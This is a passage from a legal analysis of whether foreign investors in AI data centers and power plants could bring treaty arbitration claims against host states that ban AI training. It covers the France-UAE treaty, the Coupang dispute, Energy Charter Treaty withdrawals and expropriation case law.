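Australia also made an investment agreement with the UAE, alongside a trade agreement that took effect on 1 October 2025 (Prime Minister of Australia's *UAE trade agreement to come into effect*). The official text, DFAT's *Agreement between the United Arab Emirates and Australia*, covers both existing and new investments. A clause reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Australia* (2024) lets either state deny the benefits to certain companies that investors from a third country own or control. The Australian government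 announced in 2022 that it would not accept investor arbitration in new agreements, so a UAE fund with a site in Sydney would probably have to rely on its own government to raise a breach with Australia.

### The UAE-backed campus in France

Campus AI, a group of data centers planned in France, is the clearest example of a large Gulf stake in an allied country. MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology investor that helped buy Aligned, is a partner in the joint venture with Bpifrance (the French state investment bank), Mistral (a French AI developer) and Nvidia. The partners announced the venture in May 2025 and expected its first campus, in the Paris region, to reach 1.4 gigawatts (École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025)).

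The first campus is at Fouju, southeast of Paris. The French grid operator RTE (2026) has signed a contract to supply 240 megawatts there by the end of 2027 and a second stage of 700 megawatts before the end of 2029. Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the partners said they would soon choose a second site and aimed for up to 3 gigawatts across the country. Most of the power, and probably most of the spending, is still to come. A training ban in 2027 would therefore give MGX a much smaller claim than the same ban in 2030.

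MGX would rely on the 1991 treaty between France and the UAE, the *Agreement concerning the reciprocal promotion and protection of investments* (published by the United Nations in 1996). Public reports do not make clear which company holds MGX's shares in the joint venture, but this matters less under the treaty than it would in the United States. The treaty covers minority and indirect shareholdings, so MGX could hold its stake through another company and still claim in its own name. That company might also qualify, because the treaty's definition of a UAE company includes companies that UAE companies effectively control. The treaty has no denial of benefits clause.

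The treaty gives MGX the usual protections: fair and equitable treatment, national and most-favored-nation treatment, and compensation for direct or indirect expropriation. If France has given MGX a specific undertaking with better terms, those terms apply.

The compensation rule favors the investor because it bases the amount on the investment's real value in normal economic conditions, before any threat of dispossession. If Campus AI lost value because investors expected a ban, MGX could ask a tribunal to ignore that loss.

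MGX would first have to try to settle the dispute with France. If six months passed without a settlement, either side could take it to ICSID, and MGX would not have to go through the French courts beforehand. France could end the treaty with one year's notice, but a sunset clause would protect existing investments for another twenty years. If France gave notice in January 2027, the treaty would end in January 2028, and investments made by then would be protected until January 2048. The treaty would probably not cover money MGX invested after January 2028.

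MGX's French partners would both help and hurt it. Bpifrance is a state bank, so a ban would cost the French state money, and France might want to choose the campus for a joint project. But if France closed the campus under a general ban, Bpifrance and Mistral would lose money too, and MGX would find it hard to argue that France had singled it out as a foreign owner.

A ban might come from the EU instead of the French parliament. MGX would still have to sue France, because the EU is not a party to the 1991 treaty. France would probably argue that EU law left it no choice, and MGX could answer that a state remains responsible for what it does on its own territory.

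### Can a sovereign wealth fund bring a claim?

ICSID hears disputes between a state and a national of another state, but not between two states. A host state may therefore object that a sovereign wealth fund is really a foreign government. In 1972, Aron Broches, the World Bank lawyer who led the drafting of the ICSID Convention, proposed that a state-owned company can bring a claim unless it was acting as an agent of its government or performing an essentially governmental function. Tribunals have generally followed this test, although the convention does not contain it.

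The leading decision is *CSOB v. Slovakia*. CSOB, a bank controlled by the Czech state, sued Slovakia over loans connected with the breakup of Czechoslovakia. Slovakia argued that the bank had been carrying out Czech government policy. In 1999 the tribunal accepted that much of the bank's work had served the state's purposes, but it allowed the claim to go ahead because the work was commercial in nature, which it held mattered more than the purpose.

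In 2017, the tribunal in *BUCG v. Yemen* allowed a Chinese state-owned builder to bring a claim over the loss of its contract for an airport terminal in Sana'a. Yemen had objected that the Chinese government controlled the company. The tribunal looked at the company's role in this particular project and found that it had competed for the contract and worked as an ordinary contractor.

Abu Dhabi's state investors have already used these rules against US allies. In 2015, Dutch subsidiaries of IPIC, the emirate's state oil investment company, brought an ICSID case against South Korea over tax on the sale of a refinery business, but dropped it the next year. Masdar, then owned by Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state fund that later helped found MGX, sued Spain over cuts to solar subsidies. Spain argued that the claimant was in effect part of the Abu Dhabi government. The tribunal disagreed and awarded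 Masdar €64.5 million in 2018.

A sovereign wealth fund can also sue in its own name. Oman's State General Reserve Fund sued Bulgaria at ICSID in 2015 after a bank in which it held shares collapsed, and lost in 2019. No ICSID tribunal is publicly known to have refused to hear a state-owned company's claim because the company was acting for its government.

The rule would still be harder to apply to buying strategic AI capacity than to building an airport. In February 2025 the French and UAE governments agreed on a plan for a large AI campus in France, three months before MGX and its partners announced their joint venture. MGX's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. France could use these facts to argue that MGX was carrying out a government decision to secure computing power abroad.

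MGX would reply that it bought shares in a business alongside private companies to make a profit, and that it also manages money for outside investors. Under the approach in *CSOB*, this should usually be enough, because a strategic motive does not make a share purchase governmental. A tribunal might treat at least some of the investment as the work of a state if MGX had reserved part of the campus for UAE ministries or the armed forces, or if officials in Abu Dhabi decided which models it could train.

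Losing this argument might not end a case against France. Under the 1991 treaty, the UAE government, including local authorities such as the emirate of Abu Dhabi, is an investor. If the ICSID Convention cannot apply, the dispute goes to a tribunal set up for that one case. MGX would then lose some of the advantages of an ICSID award, which national courts cannot set aside.

Canada's agreement with the UAE also counts the state and government-owned enterprises as investors. Many older treaties refer only to nationals and companies, so they are more likely to lead to a dispute over whether the fund qualifies. A member of the International Chamber of Commerce's arbitration court claims in Gulf Times' *Qatar signs over 50 bilateral agreements* that Qatar's treaties protect its sovereign fund and state-owned companies. He is probably right about most of them, but a tribunal would go by the wording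 of the particular treaty.

### Coupang's investors and South Korea

Technology investors have already threatened an American ally with a treaty claim. On 22 January 2026 two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Altimeter, gave South Korea notice that they intend to claim billions of dollars under its free trade agreement with the United States. They own shares worth more than $1.5 billion in Coupang, an American online retailer whose main business is in South Korea. Their *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026) accuses the government of using a data breach as a pretext to destroy the company and help its Korean and Chinese competitors.

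The firms' main argument is discrimination. They note that the competition regulator fined Coupang more than $100 million in 2024 for favoring its own products in search results, while its Korean rival Naver was fined $23 million for altering its search algorithms. They also quote President Lee Jae Myung as calling for penalties that would make companies fear collapse. These are the firms' allegations, and no tribunal has ruled on them. The owner of a closed data center could make a similar argument only if the government spared comparable sites.

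The notice gave the government 90 days to change course before arbitration could begin (Axios' *U.S. investors sue South Korea over Coupang "discrimination"* (2026)). Three more shareholders, Abrams Capital, Durable Capital Partners and Foxhaven, joined the challenge in February, according to their Business Wire announcement. South Korea's justice ministry confirmed receiving notices from five investors in all (Financial News' *Three More Coupang Shareholders File ISDS Notices of Intent* (2026)).

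Greenoaks and Altimeter also asked the US government to investigate South Korea's conduct under American trade law. They withdrew that request in March but continued to pursue arbitration (MLex's *Coupang's US investors drop USTR petition, still pursue arbitration under FTA* (2026)). Investors can thus combine a treaty claim with pressure from their own government. A Gulf fund facing a training ban could try the same approach, though its government would help less if it had agreed to the ban.

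The notices have not visibly softened South Korea's position. In June its privacy regulator fined Coupang 423 billion won, or about $315 million, over a breach that it says affected more than 37 million users. The investors had said in their notice that the intruder kept data from about 3,000 accounts. In July the government disputed a US congressional report that accused it of discrimination (ABC News' *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang* (2026)). On 5 November a Seoul court rejected a suit by Coupang against the fine (The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026)). By early December there was no public sign that the investors had formally filed for arbitration.

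The case is useful for data center investors because the shareholders acted without the company. The head of Greenoaks, who sits on Coupang's board, told Axios that he brought the case independently of the company. A minority owner of a data center might likewise threaten a claim while its partners tried to stay on good terms with the host state. However, Corrs Chambers Westgarth warns that some treaties may not protect a passive shareholding.

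White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* describes two other recent disputes between Chinese companies and American allies. Wingtech sent the Netherlands a notice of dispute after the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, Wingtech's chipmaking subsidiary. The camera maker Hikvision threatened Canada with a treaty claim after the government ordered it to stop all operations there on national security grounds. Hikvision's complaint is closer to one the owner of Site B might bring, because it too concerns a government order to shut down an existing business.

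## Does the Energy Charter Treaty protect AI data centers?

The Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) probably does not protect an AI data center, because it covers businesses that produce and supply energy, and a data center mainly uses it. A power plant that serves a data center probably qualifies, but only if its owner comes from a member state and invested before the host state left the treaty. Most large western European countries have left. The ECT matters most to investors without a BIT, such as Japanese companies in France and Germany.

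### What counts as an energy investment

Most BITs protect investments in any industry, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *Energy Charter Treaty disputes* explains that the ECT covers only the energy sector. An investor therefore has to satisfy two definitions in the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Energy Charter Treaty* (1994).

Article 1(6) covers many kinds of assets, including property, shares, debt, contract rights and permits, whether the investor owns them directly or through other companies. But the asset must be associated with an "Economic Activity in the Energy Sector". Article 1(5) defines this by listing activities ranging from fuel exploration to production, storage, transmission, trade and sale. Electricity is one of the products covered, but the list does not include using it.

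A data center owner could argue that "associated with" is a loose phrase. The main precedent is the 2008 award in *Amto v. Ukraine*, summarized in Charalampidou's *Range of Disputes under the Energy Charter Treaty* (2018). Amto, a Latvian company, owned 67.2% of a Ukrainian firm that did electrical installation and repairs at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Ukraine objected that this was not an energy investment. The tribunal held that association is a question of degree that depends mainly on the facts. It accepted jurisdiction because the firm's work was directly related to producing electricity, but Amto lost on the merits.

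The tribunal also said that a contract with an energy producer does not count as an energy investment if its subject has no functional relationship with the energy sector. The Ukrainian firm helped a power station run, whereas a data center only buys electricity. If buying a lot of electricity were enough, every aluminum smelter would also be an energy investment.

A pending case could test this limit. Aceris Law's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026) reports that the steelmaker ArcelorMittal is suing Italy under the ECT over a €2 billion investment in an Italian steel company. The steelworks mainly consumes energy, although it also has its own power plants. A ruling that the treaty protects the whole business would help data center owners considerably. The tribunal may never decide that question, because ArcelorMittal took over the steelworks in 2018,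 after Italy had left the treaty in 2016.

It is much easier to argue that the treaty protects an on-site power plant. The states that adopted the treaty agreed on a list of example activities that includes building and running power stations. It should not matter that the plant has only one customer, because production is itself a listed activity. There is a good argument for batteries too, since storage is also listed. New data centers in Ireland must have on-site generation or batteries, so each will include something that looks like an energy asset.

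Two other parts of a data center might qualify. One is a private transmission line or substation, because it carries electricity. The other is the equipment some Nordic data centers use to sell waste heat to district heating networks, because the treaty covers the distribution of heat to multiple premises. These arguments would probably protect only that equipment, which is worth far less than the chips and buildings.

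### Power contracts and companies that own both

Data centers often buy electricity under contracts that last ten years or more. Such a contract is part of the power company's investment, because Article 1(6) includes contract rights associated with an investment. The owner of Plant C, the imaginary gas plant that sells all its power to Site B, could therefore base a claim on the contract as well as the turbines.

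Site B could not easily rely on the same contract. Even sellers with only a contract have had mixed results. In 2005 the tribunal in *Petrobart v. Kyrgyz Republic* accepted a contract to supply gas condensate, a liquid fuel, as an investment. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view in *Komstroy*, holding that a claim for payment under an electricity supply contract with no connection to an investment was not itself an investment. As a buyer, Site B is further from the energy business than either seller. If Site B had promised to pay for power whether or not it used the power, a training ban would increase its losses but would not make it an energy company.

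Suppose one company owns both Site B, which cost $20 billion, and Plant C, which cost $1 billion. It could argue that they are a single investment because nobody would have built one without the other. Tribunals sometimes look at a project as a whole. The host state would reply that the treaty gives no right to conduct activities outside the energy sector, as the states made explicit when they adopted it. The host state has the better argument, since about 95% of the money went into computing. A tribunal would most likely protect the plant but not the data center, which would reduce the largest possible claim from $21 billion to $1 billion.

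Combining the two businesses could even weaken the claim for the plant. A separate power company has accounts that show what its customer paid and its own losses, but a company that supplies itself may have no real price for its electricity, so it would have to prove the plant's value some other way.

### Which countries are still members

The United States, Canada and South Korea never joined the treaty, although the United States took part in the 1994 conference that adopted it. Australia signed but did not ratify, and in 2021 it gave notice that it did not intend to ratify, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty*. Of the main US allies with large data center industries, Japan is the only full member that has not left or given notice of withdrawal.

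Many European governments left because the treaty let fossil fuel companies challenge climate policy. Gibson Dunn's *Modernised Energy Charter Treaty Has Finally Been Approved* reports that when the UK gave notice in 2024, it blamed the failure of efforts to align the treaty with net zero. Iceland, Ireland, Romania, Bulgaria, Moldova and Sweden followed in 2026, according to notices published by the Energy Charter Secretariat (2026).

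A withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. Lithuania's notice of 7 August 2025 took effect on 8 August 2026, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2025). By the same count, Sweden remains a member until its notice of 6 October 2026 takes effect on 7 October 2027.

| Host | Status in December 2026 | Exit takes effect | Sunset period ends |
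|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Member | – | – |
| France | Left | 8 December 2023 | December 2043 |
| Germany | Left | 20 December 2023 | December 2043 |
| UK | Left | 2025 | 2045 |
| Netherlands | Left | 28 June 2025 | June 2045 |
| European Union | Left | 28 June 2025 | June 2045 |
| Ireland | Has given notice | 28 April 2027 | April 2047 |
| Sweden | Has given notice | 7 October 2027 | October 2047 |

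Italy, Poland, Luxembourg, Slovenia, Portugal, Spain and Denmark have also left. *Fresh wave of countries abandons Energy Charter Treaty* (May 2026), a press release from the climate campaign group CAN Europe, listed twelve EU states that were staying in, including Austria, Belgium, Finland and Greece.

The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait are not members, so a Gulf fund would need a holding company in a member country. The original treaty has a denial of benefits clause, so the holding company would need to do real business there, though perhaps not much. The *Amto* tribunal was satisfied with an office in Latvia and a small permanent staff.

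### The sunset clause

A state that leaves the ECT remains bound for another twenty years toward investments that the treaty covered on the day it left. The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notifications of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* confirms this reading of Article 47(3). A Japanese company that owned a German power plant on 20 December 2023 is therefore protected until December 2043. A plant it built in 2024 would have no protection, because Germany's treaty obligations no longer extended to new investments.

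Protection depends on when the investor itself made its investment. A Japanese company that bought a German power station in 2025 would probably be too late, however long the station had been running. A plant that was half built on the exit date is harder to classify. The owner could claim for its land, permits and the money already spent, but a tribunal might exclude what it spent afterward.

This timing excludes most investments from the AI boom in France and Germany. The partners in Campus AI, for example, announced their venture in May 2025, seventeen months after France left. The UK left later, so somewhat more of its energy projects will qualify. A Japanese owner of a British power plant might be able to choose between the ECT and the CPTPP, and the ECT's older text is more generous to investors.

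### The modernized treaty

In December 2024 the members adopted the Energy Charter Conference's *Amendments to the Energy Charter Treaty* (2024). The amendments enter into force only after three-quarters of the members ratify them, and then only for those that have ratified them. Slovakia and Croatia did so in 2026. Members that did not opt out have applied the amendments provisionally since 3 September 2025.

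Aceris Law's list of these countries includes Sweden, Ireland, Greece and Türkiye. Switzerland, Belgium, Finland and the Czech Republic are among those that opted out. Japan is on neither list, so a foreign owner of a Japanese power plant would have to check which text applies. Countries that had already left, such as Germany and the UK, remain under the old text during their sunset periods.

The revised text would not bring data centers into the treaty. It adds carbon capture to the list of energy activities but still leaves out energy use. It also makes claims harder in several ways:

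- An investing company must have substantial business in its home country, which a tribunal can judge by its premises, staff, turnover and taxes.
- An investor can rely on its expectations only if the state made a clear and specific commitment.
- Non-discriminatory measures to protect health or safety are not indirect expropriation, except in rare cases where their effect is manifestly excessive.
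- A state may take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security, although this exception does not apply to the article on expropriation.

A separate change affects plants that burn fossil fuels. According to Aceris Law, new investments in the EU in coal, oil, gas and electrical energy, among others, lost protection on 3 September 2025, even in countries that opted out of the other changes. A Japanese company that built a gas plant like Plant C in Sweden today would probably have no ECT claim, even though Sweden is still a member.

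### Claims between EU countries

An investor from one EU country faces a further obstacle, the intra-EU objection, when bringing a claim against another EU country. This matters in practice because about 70% of the 162 ECT cases that Aceris Law counted up to December 2023 were between an EU investor and an EU state.

The objection comes from a health insurance dispute in which Achmea, a Dutch insurer, won about €22 million from Slovakia under a bilateral investment treaty (BIT). Slovakia challenged the award in the German courts, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2018 that court ruled that EU law forbids arbitration clauses like the one Achmea used in treaties between member states. A tribunal may have to interpret EU law but, unlike a national court, cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice, so the court feared that EU law would be interpreted inconsistently.

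In *Komstroy*, three years later, the court applied the same rule to the ECT. The case was between a Ukrainian investor and Moldova, neither of them in the EU, and reached the court only because the arbitration had its legal seat in Paris. Investors have therefore argued that the court did not need to decide whether the rule applied to the ECT. The ruling is still a clear statement of EU law, and courts in member states have to follow it.

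Arbitrators have usually not followed it. Their authority comes from the ECT, whose original text has no exception for claims within the EU. Article 16 also provides that when the ECT overlaps with another treaty, the terms more favorable to the investor prevail. Singapore's international commercial court accepted this argument in January 2026, when it upheld an award of £183 million against Poland. In *Green Power v. Spain*, however, a tribunal seated in Stockholm accepted the objection in 2022 and dismissed the claim.

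The EU and every member state except Hungary tried to settle the matter by signing a separate treaty on 18 February 2026. They agreed that the ECT's arbitration clause "cannot and never could" support a claim by an EU investor against an EU state, and that the sunset clause does not preserve one. The treaty's text accompanies the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025). It took effect for Germany and Sweden on 25 June 2026, for France on 11 July and for Bulgaria on 3 September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026).

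The word "never" matters because the governments present this as an interpretation of the old treaty. An investor could seriously argue that it is a disguised amendment, meant to remove protection that the sunset clause had promised for twenty years. But an investor that had not yet filed a claim had not accepted the offer to arbitrate, and the two states most concerned have now agreed in a binding treaty that no such offer exists. Earlier tribunals had less support for that conclusion, since a similar declaration by EU governments in 2024 was only political.

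The modernized ECT contains its own ban on these claims. Turner points out in *The ECT Reform Finally Moves Forward* that the ban applies even if the arbitration has its seat outside the EU. The ban does not help Germany directly, because Germany left the treaty before the members adopted the modernized version.

### What could a Swedish investor still do?

Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, used the ECT to sue Germany over its nuclear phase-out. A Swedish company would find it much harder to bring a similar claim today.

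The investor could sue in the German courts, which the 2026 agreement allows, and rely on property rights in German and EU law. This is its most dependable option, and it is available to owners of data centers as well as owners of power plants.

The company could still file an ECT claim if its energy investment predated Germany's exit. The Swedish government would then be expected to help Germany bring the agreement to the tribunal's attention. German courts have already ruled against similar claims by RWE and Uniper over the Dutch coal ban. Even if the company won, it would have to look for German state property outside the EU, because courts inside the EU would not enforce the award. According to Haynes Boone's *ECT Withdrawals Don’t End Investor Protection* (2026), the outcome of such enforcement efforts depends on where the investor brings them.

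A third possibility is to invest through a genuine business outside the EU. Germany's BIT with the UAE, for instance, is not limited to energy. A Swedish group with a real subsidiary in Abu Dhabi might get better protection for a German data center than the ECT offered. The group would have to set up this structure before a training ban was foreseeable.

### Plant C in Germany

Suppose Plant C is in Germany and loses its only customer when a training ban closes Site B. The owner's position under the Energy Charter Treaty depends on the owner's nationality and on when it invested.

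| Owner | Built before 20 December 2023 | Built after that date |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Protection until December 2043 | No ECT claim against Germany, and no BIT |
| Swedish | Sunset clause might apply, but the 2026 agreement bars arbitration | No ECT claim |

Only the Japanese owner of the older plant has a strong basis for arbitration. The agreement between EU states does not affect this owner, because Japan is not a party and the agreement expressly preserves the rights of other ECT members. But if the plant dates from 2020 and started supplying Site B in 2025, Germany could argue that the supply contract is a new investment, made too late to be protected. The owner would reply that the contract is how its old investment earns money. A tribunal might accept the claim but value the plant without the income from Site B, and the owner could then recover very little.

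If the EU imposed the training ban, the Japanese owner of a newer plant might also be able to sue the EU. The EU was a member of the ECT until 28 June 2025, and the treaty defines the EU's territory as that of its member states. A company that built Plant C in 2024 could argue that it had invested in the EU's territory while the EU was still bound, even though Germany had left. Investors cannot sue the EU at ICSID, but the ECT also allows arbitration under other rules. The oil company Klesch is already suing the EU, along with Germany and Denmark, over a windfall tax. No tribunal appears to have decided whether an investor can bring a claim based on the gap between the two exits. The 2026 agreement is meant to stop a Swedish owner from bringing such a claim, since it covers claims against the EU as well as member states.

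## Would a training ban amount to expropriation?

A training ban would probably not be an expropriation if it left a data center free to run finished models. If the ban forced the site to close, the answer would depend on what the owner could still sell, the wording of the treaty, and whether the ban was a genuine safety measure. The owner would have its strongest claim if the state took or destroyed the chips.

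### What counts as expropriation

In a direct expropriation, the state takes title to property or seizes it outright. Lightfoot and colleagues give the example of a Russian presidential decree that transferred a building to a government department even though a foreign investor's joint venture had a long-term right to use it. If a training ban amounted to expropriation, it would normally be indirect, because the owner would keep title to the site but lose its value or use.

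Treaties usually allow a state to expropriate if it acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and pays compensation. A state that meets the other conditions but does not pay still breaches the treaty. A government that banned training would probably deny that it had expropriated anything, so most of the argument would be about whether the owner's loss counted as an expropriation.

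### How much must the owner lose?

Tribunals ask whether the state substantially deprived the investor of the value, use or control of its investment. Eftekhar refers AI investors to *Telenor v. Hungary*, in which the tribunal found in 2006 that a levy on a Norwegian company's mobile phone business fell far short of such a deprivation.

No treaty sets the percentage of its value an investment must lose before a regulation counts as expropriation, but a 2009 case gives a rough idea. Glamis Gold, a Canadian company, argued that new California rules on refilling open-pit mines had made its $49 million gold project worthless. The tribunal found that the project was still worth more than $20 million and rejected the expropriation claim. Losing around half of an investment's value may therefore not be enough.

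An expropriation claim may also fail if the investor loses one line of business but can carry on with others. In *Feldman v. Mexico* (2002), the tribunal found no expropriation where an American could no longer export cigarettes through his Mexican company but still controlled it and could use it for other business. *Methanex v. US, Final Award* (2005) quoted this reasoning in rejecting the claim over California's ban on a gasoline additive. The tribunal also doubted that lost customers and market share could support an expropriation claim on their own. A data center owner that had lost only its training customers would face the same doubt.

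Whether a ban amounts to expropriation can depend largely on what a tribunal counts as the investment. Uruguay allowed each cigarette brand to have only one version, which forced Philip Morris to withdraw seven of the thirteen varieties it sold there. The company argued that each variety was a separate investment and that Uruguay had destroyed seven of them. Uruguay compared its rule to an asbestos regulation that closed seven of an investor's thirteen buildings, and said that only the effect on the whole group should count. The tribunal held that whether to assess the business as a whole depends largely on the facts. It did so in this case because the rule had affected the whole business and the company had responded by changing prices across its whole range.

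Whether the tribunal considers data centers together or separately could decide the claim of a fund that owns several. The fund with 40% of Sites A and B has $16 billion invested in them, $8 billion in each. If Site A loses a tenth of its value and Site B becomes worthless, the fund loses $8.8 billion, or 55% of the total. That might not be a substantial deprivation if the tribunal considers both sites together, but the loss of Site B clearly would be if the tribunal considers it separately. The fund would have a better argument for separating the sites if each had its own company, loans and customers.

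### The police powers principle

A training ban may not be an expropriation even if it causes investors a total loss. Under the police powers principle, a state does not have to compensate investors for genuine, non-discriminatory regulation in the public interest.

Of the leading precedents, the Methanex case is the closest to a ban on a dangerous technology. *The final decision in Methanex v. United States* (2005) recounts that California's governor ordered a ban on the gasoline additive MTBE in March 1999 and gave the industry until the end of 2002 to comply. The order followed a University of California study of the additive's effects on water. Methanex claimed that the real aim was to hand its market to American ethanol producers, one of which had donated to the governor's campaign. The tribunal found no evidence of that aim.

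The Methanex tribunal held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor that it would not regulate. Methanex had received no such promise and knew that American regulators often banned chemicals. This was only a second reason for rejecting the claim, because the tribunal had also found that it lacked jurisdiction. But another tribunal applied the police powers principle in 2010, when it rejected an American company's claim over Canada's restrictions on the pesticide lindane.

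*Saluka v. Czech Republic* is more useful to a state that closes a data center, because the investor in that case lost its entire investment. Saluka, a Dutch company in Japan's Nomura group, owned about 46% of IPB, a large Czech bank. In June 2000, when IPB was close to collapse, the central bank put it under forced administration, and the administrator sold the business to a competitor for one crown. Saluka claimed $1.9 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Saluka v. Czech Republic*.

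A state can defeat an expropriation claim and still have to pay a large sum. In Saluka v. Czech Republic (2006), the tribunal accepted that Saluka had lost its investment in the bank IPB but found no expropriation, because the central bank had lawfully used its power to regulate banks. Saluka won its claim for fair and equitable treatment, mainly because the government had helped other troubled banks but not IPB. UNCTAD lists an award of 6 billion crowns, or $281 million.

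Philip Morris challenged a second Uruguayan rule, which required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of each pack. In 2016 the tribunal found that neither rule was an expropriation. The company's business in Uruguay still had substantial value and had become more profitable since 2011. The tribunal also found that both rules were a valid use of police powers because they were non-discriminatory, proportionate and adopted in good faith to protect health. The company lost all its claims and had to reimburse Uruguay $7 million, according to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*.

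The tribunal's approach to evidence would help a government defending a training ban. Uruguay could not show how much each rule had reduced smoking on its own, but the tribunal was satisfied that both rules aimed to protect health and could contribute to it. Similarly, a government might not have to prove that Site B would have trained a dangerous model. It would still need a credible record of why it considered such training dangerous and why a milder rule would not have worked.

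Philip Morris had also argued that owning a trademark gave the company a right to use it. The tribunal held instead that an owner can stop competitors from using its trademark but has no absolute right to use it free of regulation. A host state could argue by analogy that a permit to run a data center does not include a permanent right to train AI models there. That argument alone would not defeat a claim, since the tribunal still treated the trademarks as property that a state could expropriate.

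### Older and newer treaties

Most older treaties mention indirect expropriation without defining it, so the tribunal has to decide how far police powers extend. Many newer treaties address the subject in an annex, as the United States and Canada did in their 2004 model treaties. Under the American annex, non-discriminatory measures to protect public health, safety or the environment are not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". The annex also requires the tribunal to weigh the economic harm, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

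The table applies these differences to some of the investors most likely to have a treaty.

| Treaty | Possible claimant | Is a genuine, non-discriminatory safety rule an indirect expropriation? |
|---|---|---|
| France-UAE (1991) | MGX, over Campus AI | The text does not settle it |
| US-Bahrain (in force 2001) | Bahraini owner of an American site | The text does not settle it |
| US agreements with Korea, Singapore and Oman | Korean, Singaporean or Omani owner of an American site | Only in rare circumstances |
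| CPTPP | Japanese owner of a British, Canadian or Australian site | Only in rare circumstances |
| Canada-UAE (in force 2026) | Abu Dhabi owner of a Canadian site | No, however severe the loss |

Few treaties define "rare circumstances." Under the EU-Canada trade agreement, and in much the same way under the modernized Energy Charter Treaty, the test is whether a measure's impact is "manifestly excessive" in light of its purpose. Closing every large data center to stop a handful of training runs might meet that test, but closing only the sites that inspectors could not monitor probably would not.

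An annex does not guarantee that the state will win. Quinn Emanuel cites *Bear Creek v. Peru*, in which the government responded to local protests by revoking the decree that a Canadian company needed for its silver mine. The tribunal found an indirect expropriation in 2017, even though the Canada-Peru trade agreement has such an annex. Peru had acted against one company without giving it a chance to respond, whereas a training ban would apply to a whole industry.

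### Awards that required payment despite a good purpose

Some tribunals have held that a state must pay for what it takes, however good its reasons. The best-known example is *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica*. An American-owned company bought more than 15,000 hectares of Costa Rican coast and forest in 1970 to build a resort. In 1978 the government expropriated the land by decree for a national park, but it had still not paid some 22 years later, as *The Santa Elena Case* describes. In 2000 the tribunal awarded the company $16 million, including interest. It held that protecting the environment was a legitimate purpose but did not change the nature of the taking or the compensation due. But Costa Rica had accepted that it had expropriated the land, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a regulation was an expropriation.

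*Metalclad v. Mexico*, decided the same year, is closer to a regulatory dispute. An American company built a hazardous waste landfill with federal permits, but the municipality would not let it operate. The state governor later turned the area into a nature reserve for rare cacti. The tribunal found an indirect expropriation and awarded about $16.7 million. It considered the reserve's effect on the landfill enough to establish expropriation, and saw no need to examine the governor's motives.

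In 2007 the tribunal in *Vivendi v. Argentina* reasoned that a public purpose is not enough to show that no expropriation occurred. Treaties require compensation even for expropriations that serve a public purpose. If having such a purpose meant that a measure was not an expropriation, a state would never have to pay that compensation.

This objection is serious against a broad police powers principle but weaker against a narrower one. In *Magyar Farming v. Hungary* (2019), the tribunal accepted the principle mainly for measures that enforce the law against an investor or prevent its activities from harming the public. It rejected the defense because Hungary had ended a British-owned company's farmland lease to redistribute the land, and the company's farming was not dangerous. Under this approach, a government that stops dangerous training has a stronger defense than one that wants the land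 for a park. The government stopping the training would lose much of that advantage if it closed Site B and then used the site for its own joint project.

Since 2000, tribunals have increasingly accepted the police powers principle, but they do not have to follow one another's decisions. An investor who is covered by an older treaty and has lost its entire investment would still have a serious argument that the ban was an expropriation.

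### Sites A and B

Site A's owner has a weak expropriation claim, because the site keeps operating and loses only a tenth of its value. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the tribunal held that lower profits do not amount to expropriation if the investment continues to operate. Even if the switch to inference cost Site A half its value, the claim could still fail, as Glamis Gold's did. A tribunal hearing the claim might never need to consider whether the training ban was justified.

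Site B has lost its only planned use, so its owner's claim depends on whether anyone else would buy its chips, power and buildings. Most chips that train models can also run them, so inference companies might buy them, unless many closed sites were selling at once. A grid connection could be very valuable in a region where new ones take years to get. The buildings would probably be harder to sell, because their layout and cooling suit one kind of computing. A Dutch court considered a similar question about coal plants that might burn another fuel.

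Suppose these assets would sell for $9 billion, compared with the $20 billion that Site B was worth before the ban. The fund's 40% would be worth $3.6 billion, a loss of $4.4 billion, or 55%. That is a huge loss, but it might not be a substantial deprivation. If the assets would sell for only $2 billion, the fund would have lost $7.2 billion, or 90%, and would have a much better case. The state would reply that the developer chose a design with only one use.

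Even with a 90% loss, the fund would have to overcome the police powers defense. Against a genuine, non-discriminatory ban, it would have a reasonable chance under the treaty between France and the UAE, a smaller one under an agreement with a rare-circumstances annex, and almost none under Canada's agreement with the UAE. The government could weaken the claim by letting the owner sell the chips and transfer the grid connection, but if it also banned chip resale, the owner's larger loss would strengthen the claim.

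### If the state takes or destroys the chips

A government might decide that a ban would be too easy to break while the chips remained in private hands. Suppose chips account for half of Site B's cost, or $10 billion, and officials take them for use in a joint project. This would be a direct expropriation, so an annex on indirect expropriation would not help the state, and it would have to pay for the chips even if the project made the world safer. The fund's 40% share of the chips cost $4 billion, but if a separate company owned the chips, that company would have the claim.

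The outcome is less clear if the state destroys the chips instead of using them. Lightfoot and colleagues treat the destruction of property as indirect expropriation, which would let the state rely on an annex. The owner could answer that the state seized the chips when officials carried them away, regardless of what happened to them afterward.

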